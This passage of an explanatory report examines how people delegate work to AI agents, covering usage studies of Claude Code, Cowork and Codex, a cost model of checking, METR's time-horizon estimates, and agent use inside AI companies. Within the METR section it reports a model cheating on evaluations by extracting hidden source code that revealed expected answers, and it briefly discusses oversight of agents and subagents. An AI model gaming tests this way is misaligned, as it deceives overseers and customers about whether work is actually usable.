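Moving a chat user to Claude Code would not necessarily raise their autonomy score by the same amount. People who want to hand over a whole blog post may choose Claude Code for that reason, and some may have built a pipeline that turns notes into posts. Two outputs with the same label can also involve very different work. But the comparison group includes Cowork, which is also an agent. If Cowork sessions score more like Claude Code than like chat, the gap between agents and plain chat is wider than 0.37.

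### What office workers and consumers delegate

Cowork, which Anthropic launched in January 2026, offers the abilities of Claude Code in a chat window for people who don't use a command line. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sorted 1.2 million sessions from May, from more than 600,000 organizations, into 20 kinds of work. The largest category, at 33.4% of sessions, was business processes and operations, which includes reconciling spreadsheets and merging scattered updates into one report. Content creation and copywriting came second at 16.4%. Software development and running computer systems together made up 15.7%, so more than four-fifths of sessions were for other work.

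These shares don't measure volume, because Anthropic capped the number of sessions it sampled per hour. They also don't measure how long the agent worked alone. The categories are also uneven. Legal and compliance work has its own category, with 1.3% of sessions, but finance, marketing and human resources have none, and much of their work was probably classified as business operations.

Later comparisons will be harder to make because Anthropic merged Claude Cowork and chat, for its Pro and Max plans in September and for Enterprise customers in October (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, 2026). People now start in the same place whether they are asking a question or handing over a month's accounts, much as they do in ChatGPT.

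Businesses also delegate some work through the API rather than an Anthropic app. Office and administrative tasks rose by three percentage points between August and November 2025, to 13% of API records. Two other workflows at least doubled their share in the three months to February. One was sales outreach, including researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, and the other was monitoring markets and proposing trades.

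Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied the agent in Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Personal use accounted for 55% of requests, professional use for 30% and education for 16%. The two largest subjects, online courses and shopping for goods, together made up 22%. Programming had a low share partly because few people would choose a browser agent to write software. The study is stronger evidence that consumers will let an agent act for them than that they will leave it alone for long, since finding a product and putting it in a basket may take only minutes.

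### Non-programmers inside a programmer's tool

Some use of coding agents also goes beyond programming. Anthropic had Claude classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by their main activity. Over the whole period, from October 2025 to April 2026, the main activity was writing, fixing or testing code or directing other agents in 56% of sessions, running software in 17%, planning or understanding a system in 14%, and data analysis or prose in 13%.

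Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while data analysis and writing together doubled from about 10% to 20%. That growth could have come from programmers, who also write documents and analyze data. In the roughly 70% of sessions where Claude could infer the user's occupation, the fastest-growing groups outside software were management, sales and law.

People in these sessions still made most of the planning decisions and left most of the execution to Claude. Claude took about 8 actions per prompt in sessions where the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions. It took about 16 where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions itself, so even people who left the planning to Claude usually returned after a modest amount of work.

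Knowing the subject mattered more for success than knowing how to program. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and the record contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. Users whom Claude rated as novices at the task had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. Success rates differed much less by occupation, at 30% for people in software jobs and 26% for everyone else.

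In one of the study's examples, an accountant with no experience of Python spells out the rules that a reconciliation script has to follow, then spots an unusual case that Claude's script handles wrongly. Anthropic would rate this person an expert. The rating depends partly on what users ask Claude to verify and whether they catch its mistakes, so it measures skill at checking as well as knowledge.

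The success measure favors code because a program can leave a passing test in the record, while a well-argued memo leaves similar evidence only if the user writes back to say it is good. People outside software may therefore succeed more often than 26% of the time.

### What businesses had put into production by 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and studied 20 cases in depth, across 26 fields. It found mostly simple systems. Of the agents in production, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. The builders named reliability as their greatest difficulty, largely because they struggled to tell whether an agent's work was correct.

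One prompt in Claude Code sets off about ten steps on average, so these business agents had little autonomy in 2025, even by the standard of ordinary supervised programming. The survey came before Cowork and ChatGPT Work, and models have improved a great deal since, so its step counts are out of date for late 2026. The difficulty of checking that an agent's work is correct is less likely to have gone away, because it depends on the work as well as the model.

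### Why programming leads

The usual explanation for programming's lead is that code is quick and easy to check. A programmer can run automatic tests in seconds and restore the earlier version if the new one fails. The agent can run the same tests itself, as it did when repairing the login code, and correct its mistakes without waiting for anyone. Easy checking also helps AI companies train models, because a program can grade answers to millions of problems.

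A small calculation shows how much checking costs can matter. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes by hand. Delegating it takes s minutes to explain and c minutes to check. The agent fails with probability p, the check misses a fraction m of the failures, and each missed failure costs L minutes of trouble later. If the person redoes by hand whatever the check catches, the expected cost of delegating is

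s + c + p(1 − m)T + pmL.

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes to do and 5 minutes to explain to an agent. The agent fails 30% of the time, checking misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure adds two hours. If checking takes 5 minutes, as it might with good tests, delegating takes about 30 minutes on average and saves half the time. If the task is a legal memo and checking means spending 35 minutes reading the cases it cites, delegating to an equally reliable agent takes about 60 minutes and saves no time.

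The time lost to a missed failure matters as much as the time spent checking. If a missed failure loses 20 hours instead of two, delegating even the well-tested code takes about 62 minutes on average, slightly longer than doing it by hand.

By the same formula, someone who delegates the legal memo without checking it spends 5 minutes explaining the task and accepts a 30% chance of losing two hours. The expected total is 41 minutes, less than the 60 minutes for careful delegation. Skipping the check looks even better to the person delegating if the loss falls on a client instead. Slow checking can therefore lead people to delegate without checking, as well as to avoid delegating.

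Some usage data fit this explanation. In the November 2025 chats, Claude judged that it had succeeded in 61% of software requests and 78% of requests about everyday life. Programming is still far ahead in delegation, as one would expect if catching failures easily matters more than avoiding them. The comparison is rough, because the software requests were harder and Claude was grading itself.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. In response, employees build tools to monitor the agents.

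By this argument, delegation should be slow where checking is slow and mistakes are harmful, and a lack of tests alone should not be enough to slow it. No test can show that a presentation is good, yet presentations are among the outputs where Claude gets the most autonomy. Blog posts are similar. An author can read one in a few minutes, and a dull one does little harm, so both the effort of checking (c) and the loss from a mistake (L) are small.

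Ease of checking is only one difference between programming and other work. Programmers also built these tools and naturally started with their own problems. Their materials are already text files that an agent can open, whereas the facts behind a business decision may be spread across several databases and one manager's memory. Appel and colleagues suggest that some firms will have to modernize their data before they can use AI for complex work. Organization is another obstacle. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles around AI, which takes longer than installing a program.

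Workers give different reasons. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic asked Claude users which of their tasks AI would never be able to do. The most common answers were that AI lacked the judgment, awareness of context and situational reasoning their work requires. Those are claims about ability, and the experience of 2025 and 2026 is a reason to doubt the word "never". But someone who believes a task depends on unwritten context will also find it hard to describe a correct result, so the two explanations overlap.

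Ease of checking is probably the best explanation for why coding agents can work alone for so long. It explains less well why programmers adopted them first, since familiarity with AI and accessible files could be enough to explain that. This matters for forecasting because people in other fields can become familiar with AI and make their files accessible, but checking will remain slow in some of those fields, such as medicine, where the outcome of a treatment will take as long to appear as it does now.

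### Law, medicine and finance

If checking the work is the main constraint, delegation should spread through these professions task by task. In law, a program can confirm that a cited case exists or that a contract contains a required clause, but it can't readily confirm that an argument will persuade a judge. The Claude Code study describes a lawyer who has the agent build a script to flag missing clauses across a folder of contracts. This replaces slow reading with software that the lawyer can test on contracts whose gaps are already known.

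Lawyers' use of AI agents is growing but still low. Legal occupations were among the fastest-growing groups in Claude Code, but the average legal worker in OpenAI's data got only 1.9% of their output tokens from Codex in June. Neither finding shows which legal tasks people delegate, so the prediction about clauses and arguments remains untested.

In medicine, a wrong dose or a missed diagnosis may come to light only after weeks, and the harm may be permanent. Billing codes and appointment letters are easier to check against a record. The June 2026 index provides weak evidence that people don't yet delegate long clinical jobs to AI. Work conversations about tasks that pharmacists typically do used about one-twentieth as many tokens as those about the tasks of statistical assistants, who earn about a third as much. This is consistent with people asking short questions about drugs and making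 the decisions themselves, but Anthropic matched conversations to occupations by task and doesn't know how many of the users were pharmacists.

Market monitoring and trading were among the fastest-growing API workflows in early 2026, even though trading is some of the hardest work in finance to check. Profit can be measured every day, but a reckless strategy can make money for months before it fails, so a run of good results may persuade the owner to stop watching at the wrong time. Account reconciliation is some of the easiest work to check, since an agent can compare the totals and keep working until they match, although they can also match when two errors cancel.

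## How long a task can models complete, and does that predict how they are used?

People may avoid delegating a job because checking the result is slow, or because the agent can't do the job. The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. By November 2026, METR's estimates for public models reached 27 hours. Most Claude Code turns end within a minute, but this doesn't conflict with METR's estimates, because turn length measures how long the agent runs rather than how long a human would need to do the work.

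### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times people on each task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

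Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at UC Berkeley, report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that there are typically about four attempts per task. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task, within a limit on tokens and time. A program checks whether each run succeeded, and reviewers look for runs where the agent cheated.

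The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results. If p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, METR's formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means success falls faster as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

For example, a model with α = 4.14 and β = 0.6 has a horizon of 2^6.9 minutes, or about two hours. The formula gives it a 77% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

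METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The left side of the formula is then log 4, about 1.39, and the horizon shrinks by a factor of 2^(1.39/0.6), or about 5. The model with a two-hour horizon therefore has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes.

The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) acknowledges that a model that improves on tasks it usually fails can get a lower 80% horizon as a result. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates the error in the 80% horizons at an order of magnitude. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

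A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length tends to succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. A user who learns which tasks suit an agent can therefore succeed much more than half the time.

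### From one hour to 27

| METR's estimates | Tasks | Leading model's 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | About 1 hour | About 7 months, since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 228 | 5.3 hours | 131 days since 2023, 89 days since 2024 |
| November 2026 | New set with much longer tasks | Up to 27 hours | About 3.6 months |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the leading model in March 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the leading model in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January revision, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

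The revision changed the trend, although the two versions covered mostly the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 model's fell by 57%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR concluded that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that the two versions share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so neither independently replicates the other.

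The revised tasks also soon became too short to measure the newest models well. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says the interval is so wide because there are few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of them are guesses. Estimates of long horizons also depend more on how the data are analyzed. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modeling mistake had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on these tasks.

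The November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used new tasks to extend the range. It found horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

That doubling time, about 110 days, is roughly half of the original seven months, but the change did not all happen in 2026. It falls between the doubling times METR had already published in January for models since 2023 and since 2024. The original estimate was longer partly because it included slower years before 2023.

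Across the two task sets, the horizon grew from one hour to 27 hours in the 20 months from March 2025. That is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The difference from the 3.6-month figure may come from the change of tasks as much as from the models.

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. After Opus 4.6 came out, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* raised that forecast to over 100 hours on the kind of software task in METR's suite. The 27 hours measured in November is much closer to the January forecast, although the new tasks differ from the ones Cotra had in mind.

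### Weaker results where judgment is needed

METR added open-ended tasks as well as longer ones. Some had already appeared in its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, which used five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested conceptual reasoning, using a collection of arguments that people had rated.

In November, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization. They did worse where no program could score the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. Models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's staff found useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

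Models are improving on these tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But a few grades from human judges can't be turned into a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

The 27-hour figure therefore applies to work whose result a program can check. It is weak evidence of how well models would handle a 27-hour job such as choosing a research direction or planning a merger.

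### How reliable are the estimates?

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by letting difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose in nearly a straight line elsewhere. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with only a small gain in ability. Going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, would take a much larger gain.

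Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the correction matters little for current models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they are concerned that nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond about 30 hours. If 300-hour tasks are no harder than 30-hour tasks, a modest improvement in models could raise horizons tenfold. If difficulty rises steeply over that range, horizons could appear to stall while models keep improving.

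*BRIDGE* (2026) gives some support for the straight line as an approximation. It estimates task difficulty from models' results on several benchmarks and finds that difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of the time humans take. But it calibrates that relationship on METR's data, so it is not an independent check of the human times.

METR treats each of those human times as exact, although it may rest on a handful of attempts. In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor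 of 2.3, which would put the November result of 27 hours anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizon itself because a constant error doesn't affect it. If every human completion time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had assigned its hardest tasks to its strongest people. They would have finished faster than a typical professional, making the longest tasks look too short and growth look too slow.

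Cheating is a newer problem in measuring how long a task models can complete. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. An agent that finds a shortcut past an automatic test may do the same in a customer's code, so passing does not always mean the work is usable.

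Even a precise record of past growth would not be enough to predict future growth. The LessWrong reanalysis fitted four plausible growth models to METR's data. All four fit the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

### Are the tasks like real work?

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and need little outside knowledge. METR rates them on 16 kinds of "messiness" that could make real work harder for an agent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average score of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that such tasks are a poor guide to real jobs, and notes that no model had succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

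METR accepts much of this. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knows the project would be faster. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. METR responds that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

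The critic at Transformer replied that the other fields' data have the same flaws. Many of their human times are guesses, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of these benchmarks, so the similar curves could reflect the same mistake repeated. A time horizon has little meaning where human time does not predict whether models succeed, and Nguyen and Fithian cite evidence of such cases. METR itself found little relation between human time and models' success in understanding videos, and a 2026 study by other researchers found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

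The objection is a strong reason to doubt that the 27-hour figure applies to ordinary work. It is weaker against the finding of rapid growth, because the critics have not shown that agents are failing to improve on messy tasks.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how its agents did on research tasks from its own employees. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for checking on training runs to about 25% for complex coding on the systems that run finished models.

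A 46% success rate at two to four hours implies a horizon of about that length. METR's 27 hours is 7 to 14 times as long. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon on real research work would be about 10 to 14 months behind the horizon on METR's tasks. The size of the gap is uncertain because METR and OpenAI used different models and different ways of estimating human time, and because OpenAI's employees know their projects well and so get more done in an hour than a newcomer would. Still, the gap suggests that a horizon measured on clean tasks should be cut several-fold before applying it to office work.

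### Three clocks

METR's horizon measures how long a task would take a person, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that an agent runs for 27 hours or works that long without human input. METR does not publish exact running times, but it reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they write code quickly and need fewer steps.

An agent that works five times as fast as a person finishes a 27-hour task in 5.4 hours. Faster hardware would shorten the run without changing the agent's time horizon. If the agent stops halfway to ask a question, its longest stretch without human input is 2.7 hours.

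An agent can also work without human input for far longer than the length of its task. METR would count 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could solve them separately. Yet an agent can work through all of them with nobody present. The table gives invented examples, all with an agent five times as fast as a person.

| Work | Human time per task | Running time | Longest stretch without human input |
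|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing failed login tests | 20 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Building one large program, with a question halfway | 27 hours | 5.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Solving 1,000 math problems with 25 agents at once | 1 hour | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Fixing one bug every hour for a week | 30 minutes | 6 minutes each, 17 hours in all | 1 week |

The longest unattended stretches in the table come from short tasks. Models with horizons of an hour or less could already have done these tasks, so long unattended runs don't require long horizons.

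The difference matters for safety because human time and running time are relevant to different failures. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that becomes misaligned on a particularly ambitious task. That failure concerns the size of a single goal, which human time captures better than running time. Whether a harmful mistake goes unnoticed depends more on how long the agent has run unsupervised. An hourly bug-fixing job has plenty of opportunity for unnoticed mistakes but little for the kind of misalignment in Redwood's example.

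### What the horizon can predict about use

A rising horizon means people could delegate longer tasks, but whether they do depends on what they need done, how easily they can check it and how much they trust the agent. Horizons don't translate directly into productivity gains either. METR notes that converting them into time saved would require much richer data, such as recordings of people at work. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the horizon chart also doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace.

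The usage data fit this distinction. Between the end of 2025 and November 2026, the longest time horizon METR reported rose from about five hours to 27 hours. Over most of that period, the longest turns in coding agents showed no sustained growth. Turns should have grown several-fold if their length followed the time horizon.

The size of users' requests changed much more. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who made a single request for work that would take a person at least eight hours rose several-fold. More frequent use of Codex probably doesn't explain the whole increase. People may be handing over larger jobs while agents' running times stay about the same, because faster agents and subagents finish the work sooner. This would explain both results, but they come from different products, and no study has followed the same users on both measures.

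Some users also give models tasks that exceed the horizon. A few people were already asking Codex for eight-hour jobs in December, when the longest horizon METR had estimated for any model was about five hours. A failed attempt does little harm if the user can spot it quickly. Where failure has serious consequences, models are useful only for tasks far shorter than the 50% horizon. With the β of 0.6 from the earlier example, a model with a 27-hour horizon is 80% reliable on tasks of about 5.4 hours and 95% reliable on tasks of about 54 minutes. These task lengths depend on the end of the curve that METR measures least well, but any realistic slope puts them far below the 50% horizon.

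Most requests to coding agents are small, so a longer horizon may affect them mainly by making small jobs more reliable. By the same formula, a model with a one-hour horizon completes a five-minute job about 90% of the time, and a model with a 27-hour horizon does so more than 99% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance of completing 20 such jobs in a row rises from about 11% to 87%. Someone who had to check the agent's work after every few jobs could then let it finish the list.

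Longer horizons could therefore lead to longer unattended runs even if nobody asks for a 27-hour task. The timing would depend on when users notice they can stop checking, which METR's tests do not measure.

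## Does use inside AI companies show where everyone else is heading?

The people who build AI models are well placed to notice when an agent no longer needs constant checking, because they know the models well and can run agents at almost no cost to themselves. The habits of AI companies' staff are an early sign of how much autonomous work to expect elsewhere if other workers follow the same path some months later, but they are a poor guide if they depend on conditions that other workplaces lack.

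### How a day can hold 71 hours of agent work

Johnston and colleagues found that by June 11, 2026, OpenAI's staff got 99.8% of their output tokens from Codex and the rest from ChatGPT. Heavy users dominate that total. Codex's share for the average worker was a little over 85%, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, so some employees still used chat for a noticeable part of their work.

The median employee who used Codex that day had it running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, daily running time was about 71 hours. The total can exceed 24 hours because overlapping turns all count in full. Three agents working around the clock produce 72 hours in a day, and so do nine agents working eight hours each. The researchers also count each turn entirely on the day it began, so a run from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. adds eight hours to the first day. A total of 71 hours therefore doesn't mean that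 any agent worked for days without human input, or even that any single run was long.

Running several agents at once was common at OpenAI. In the week before June 11, 28.6% of staff ran five or more at the same time at some point. Only 10.7% never ran two at once, compared with about two-thirds of users at other organizations.

Running time at the 99th percentile rose by nearly 88% in the nine weeks after April 7, so it must have started at around 38 hours. Lower percentiles gained fewer hours but grew by a larger percentage, so a few enthusiasts can't account for the growth at OpenAI, though they may have produced the growth in Claude Code's longest turns.

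### From engineers to lawyers

OpenAI's own staff were slow to adopt Codex. Through August 2025, it accounted for less than 10% of the average worker's tokens. Engineers then shifted to it first, well ahead of departments such as legal and recruiting.

| Codex's share of output tokens at OpenAI | Average engineer | Average legal or recruiting worker |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Over 50% | Close to zero |
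| March to early April 2026 | Over 90% | About 20% |
| About a month later | Over 90% | About 75% |
| June 2026 | 99% | Over 85% |

Codex's share of output tokens can rise from 20% to 75% in a month without a complete change in how people work. Suppose a recruiter gets 10,000 output tokens a month from ChatGPT and 2,500 from Codex, a 20% share for Codex. One or two long jobs could raise Codex's output to 30,000 tokens and its share to 75%, even if the recruiter asks ChatGPT as many questions as before.

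The switch coincided with an internal drive to use Codex, with training sessions and regular feedback. Codex was also improving, but that can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was selling the same product to other organizations, where the average legal worker still hardly used it in June. Johnston and colleagues reason similarly about the gaps between their groups of users. If a model's ability alone determined adoption, use should look similar wherever that model is available. They point instead to access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills and whether anyone is available to review the results.

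Engineering and coding made up more than a quarter of what OpenAI's business staff did with Codex. A recruiter at OpenAI who has an agent write a script can easily find a colleague to check it, which is harder in most recruiting departments.

### More agent hours than human hours

OpenAI's researchers use agents more than the rest of its staff. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its researchers used agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and that their use was growing faster than other teams'. The research organization logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. As recently as June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked.

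An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 agent hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the count includes subagents and agents running in parallel. The total is about ten times the median employee's 2.5 hours in June, but most of that difference may not be growth. The September figure is an average for researchers, which a few people running many agents can raise, while the June figure is a median for everyone at OpenAI who used Codex that day.

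An hour of agent time also doesn't equal an hour of human work. Agents that succeed usually work faster than people, but many attempts fail. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, its agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, so some of the 24.8 hours must have gone into work that people threw away.

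Other signs suggest that much of the running time was useful. In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers' technical problems because agents now handled much of that work.

Use was uneven even among these researchers, so unlimited access evidently isn't enough to make everyone a heavy user. By mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day at API prices, while the 90th percentile was above $7,000. By November the heaviest users were reaching $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. Fortune describes a few people who are comfortable directing many agents and a majority who use them more hesitantly.

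### What Anthropic has measured about itself

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. In September, the company's Anthropic Institute proposed measuring how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power, and published a snapshot of Anthropic's own results for each (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

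The research measurement concerns who makes the decisions as well as who does the work. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the worry as a shift from AI that collaborates with people to AI that leads, for example by choosing the direction of research. Running time can't measure this shift, because an agent could choose the next experiment in two minutes or spend all night on one that a person designed.

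The oversight measurement covers how well Anthropic can monitor agents on its systems and intervene. An agent may pass dozens of tasks to subagents, so the person who started it may see little of the resulting work. Employees wouldn't have time to read all of it afterward.

Every internal agent run uses computing power that an AI company could otherwise use for training or sell to customers. Anthropic considers computing power one of the inputs to AI research that outsiders can most easily verify.

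Anthropic expects its numbers to change if AI companies agree to slow down, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged a few days earlier. The amount of AI-led research inside a company therefore depends partly on policy, and other companies with the same models could choose differently. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check these measurements, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

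Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes one outside assessment. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, including data on AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

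These are estimates of how fast the models improved, and they can't be turned into an amount of agent work without further assumptions. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where labor includes work by both people and AI, and compute is the computing power available for research. If compute stays fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5 times as much labor. If compute grows in step with labor, twice as much of each is enough. The same acceleration is therefore compatible with very different amounts of agent work. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to expand its research computing as AI made its researchers more productive, and that AI's own share of the acceleration then falls below half.

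Outsiders can't settle this from the published report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up its competitors. It also had a commercial interest in how the findings looked, since *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment and could state its main conclusions freely, which makes them more credible than a company's own account. But much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it may not carry over to more complex work.

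### A few months ahead, or a different kind of workplace?

The best evidence that other organizations are following AI companies comes from Johnston and colleagues, who found that organizations in mid-2026 used Codex much as OpenAI had in the second half of 2025, with engineers well ahead of other employees. That would put OpenAI roughly six to eleven months ahead of these organizations. The rapid switch in OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments also suggests that late adopters can catch up quickly, since they start with a better product and can learn from colleagues who already use it.

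The programmer Willison (2026) remarked that coding with agents took off at OpenAI in 2026, as it did for almost everyone else. This is an impression and concerns only programmers, but it is consistent with AI companies being only a short time ahead of everyone else.

The average engineer outside OpenAI got 26.8% of their output tokens from Codex in June. That figure alone doesn't show whether the share is heading toward 40% or 99%, so two groups with the same share in June could be on different paths.

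Differences among OpenAI's business customers also raise doubts about a fixed delay. If typical firms were following the same exponential path as leading firms, a constant number of months behind, the ratio of leading firms' token use to theirs would stay constant. Instead, it more than tripled between January and June. Part of that rise may be an artifact, because OpenAI picks the leading firms anew each month. A fixed delay can also produce a widening ratio if the growth rate is rising. Still, typical firms were not catching up during those months.

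Cost is a more concrete obstacle. OpenAI sets no limit on its employees' use, but its customers have to pay. At API prices, $600 a day is about $150,000 a year, assuming 250 working days, and $7,000 a day is $1.75 million. Few employers would spend a second salary on each worker without good evidence of the benefit. Most jobs need fewer tokens than AI research, and falling prices will shrink the obstacle, but for now it affects customers much more than OpenAI.

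OpenAI's staff can also get expert help. For example, a lawyer there who gets a poor result can ask someone who helped build Codex. Some of the staff's use is presumably testing, and a company that sells agents has reasons to use them even when they save no time. Other companies can run similar training sessions, and some can hire experts, but they don't have the same stake in the product.

OpenAI's experience shows that lawyers and recruiters could make an agent their main AI tool with the models of spring 2026, which nobody could have inferred from the behavior of engineers. It is much weaker evidence of when other organizations will do the same. Johnston and colleagues similarly say that OpenAI is not representative of a typical organization today, but offers a view of what use may look like once the obstacles to adoption are small.

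### The example of factory electrification

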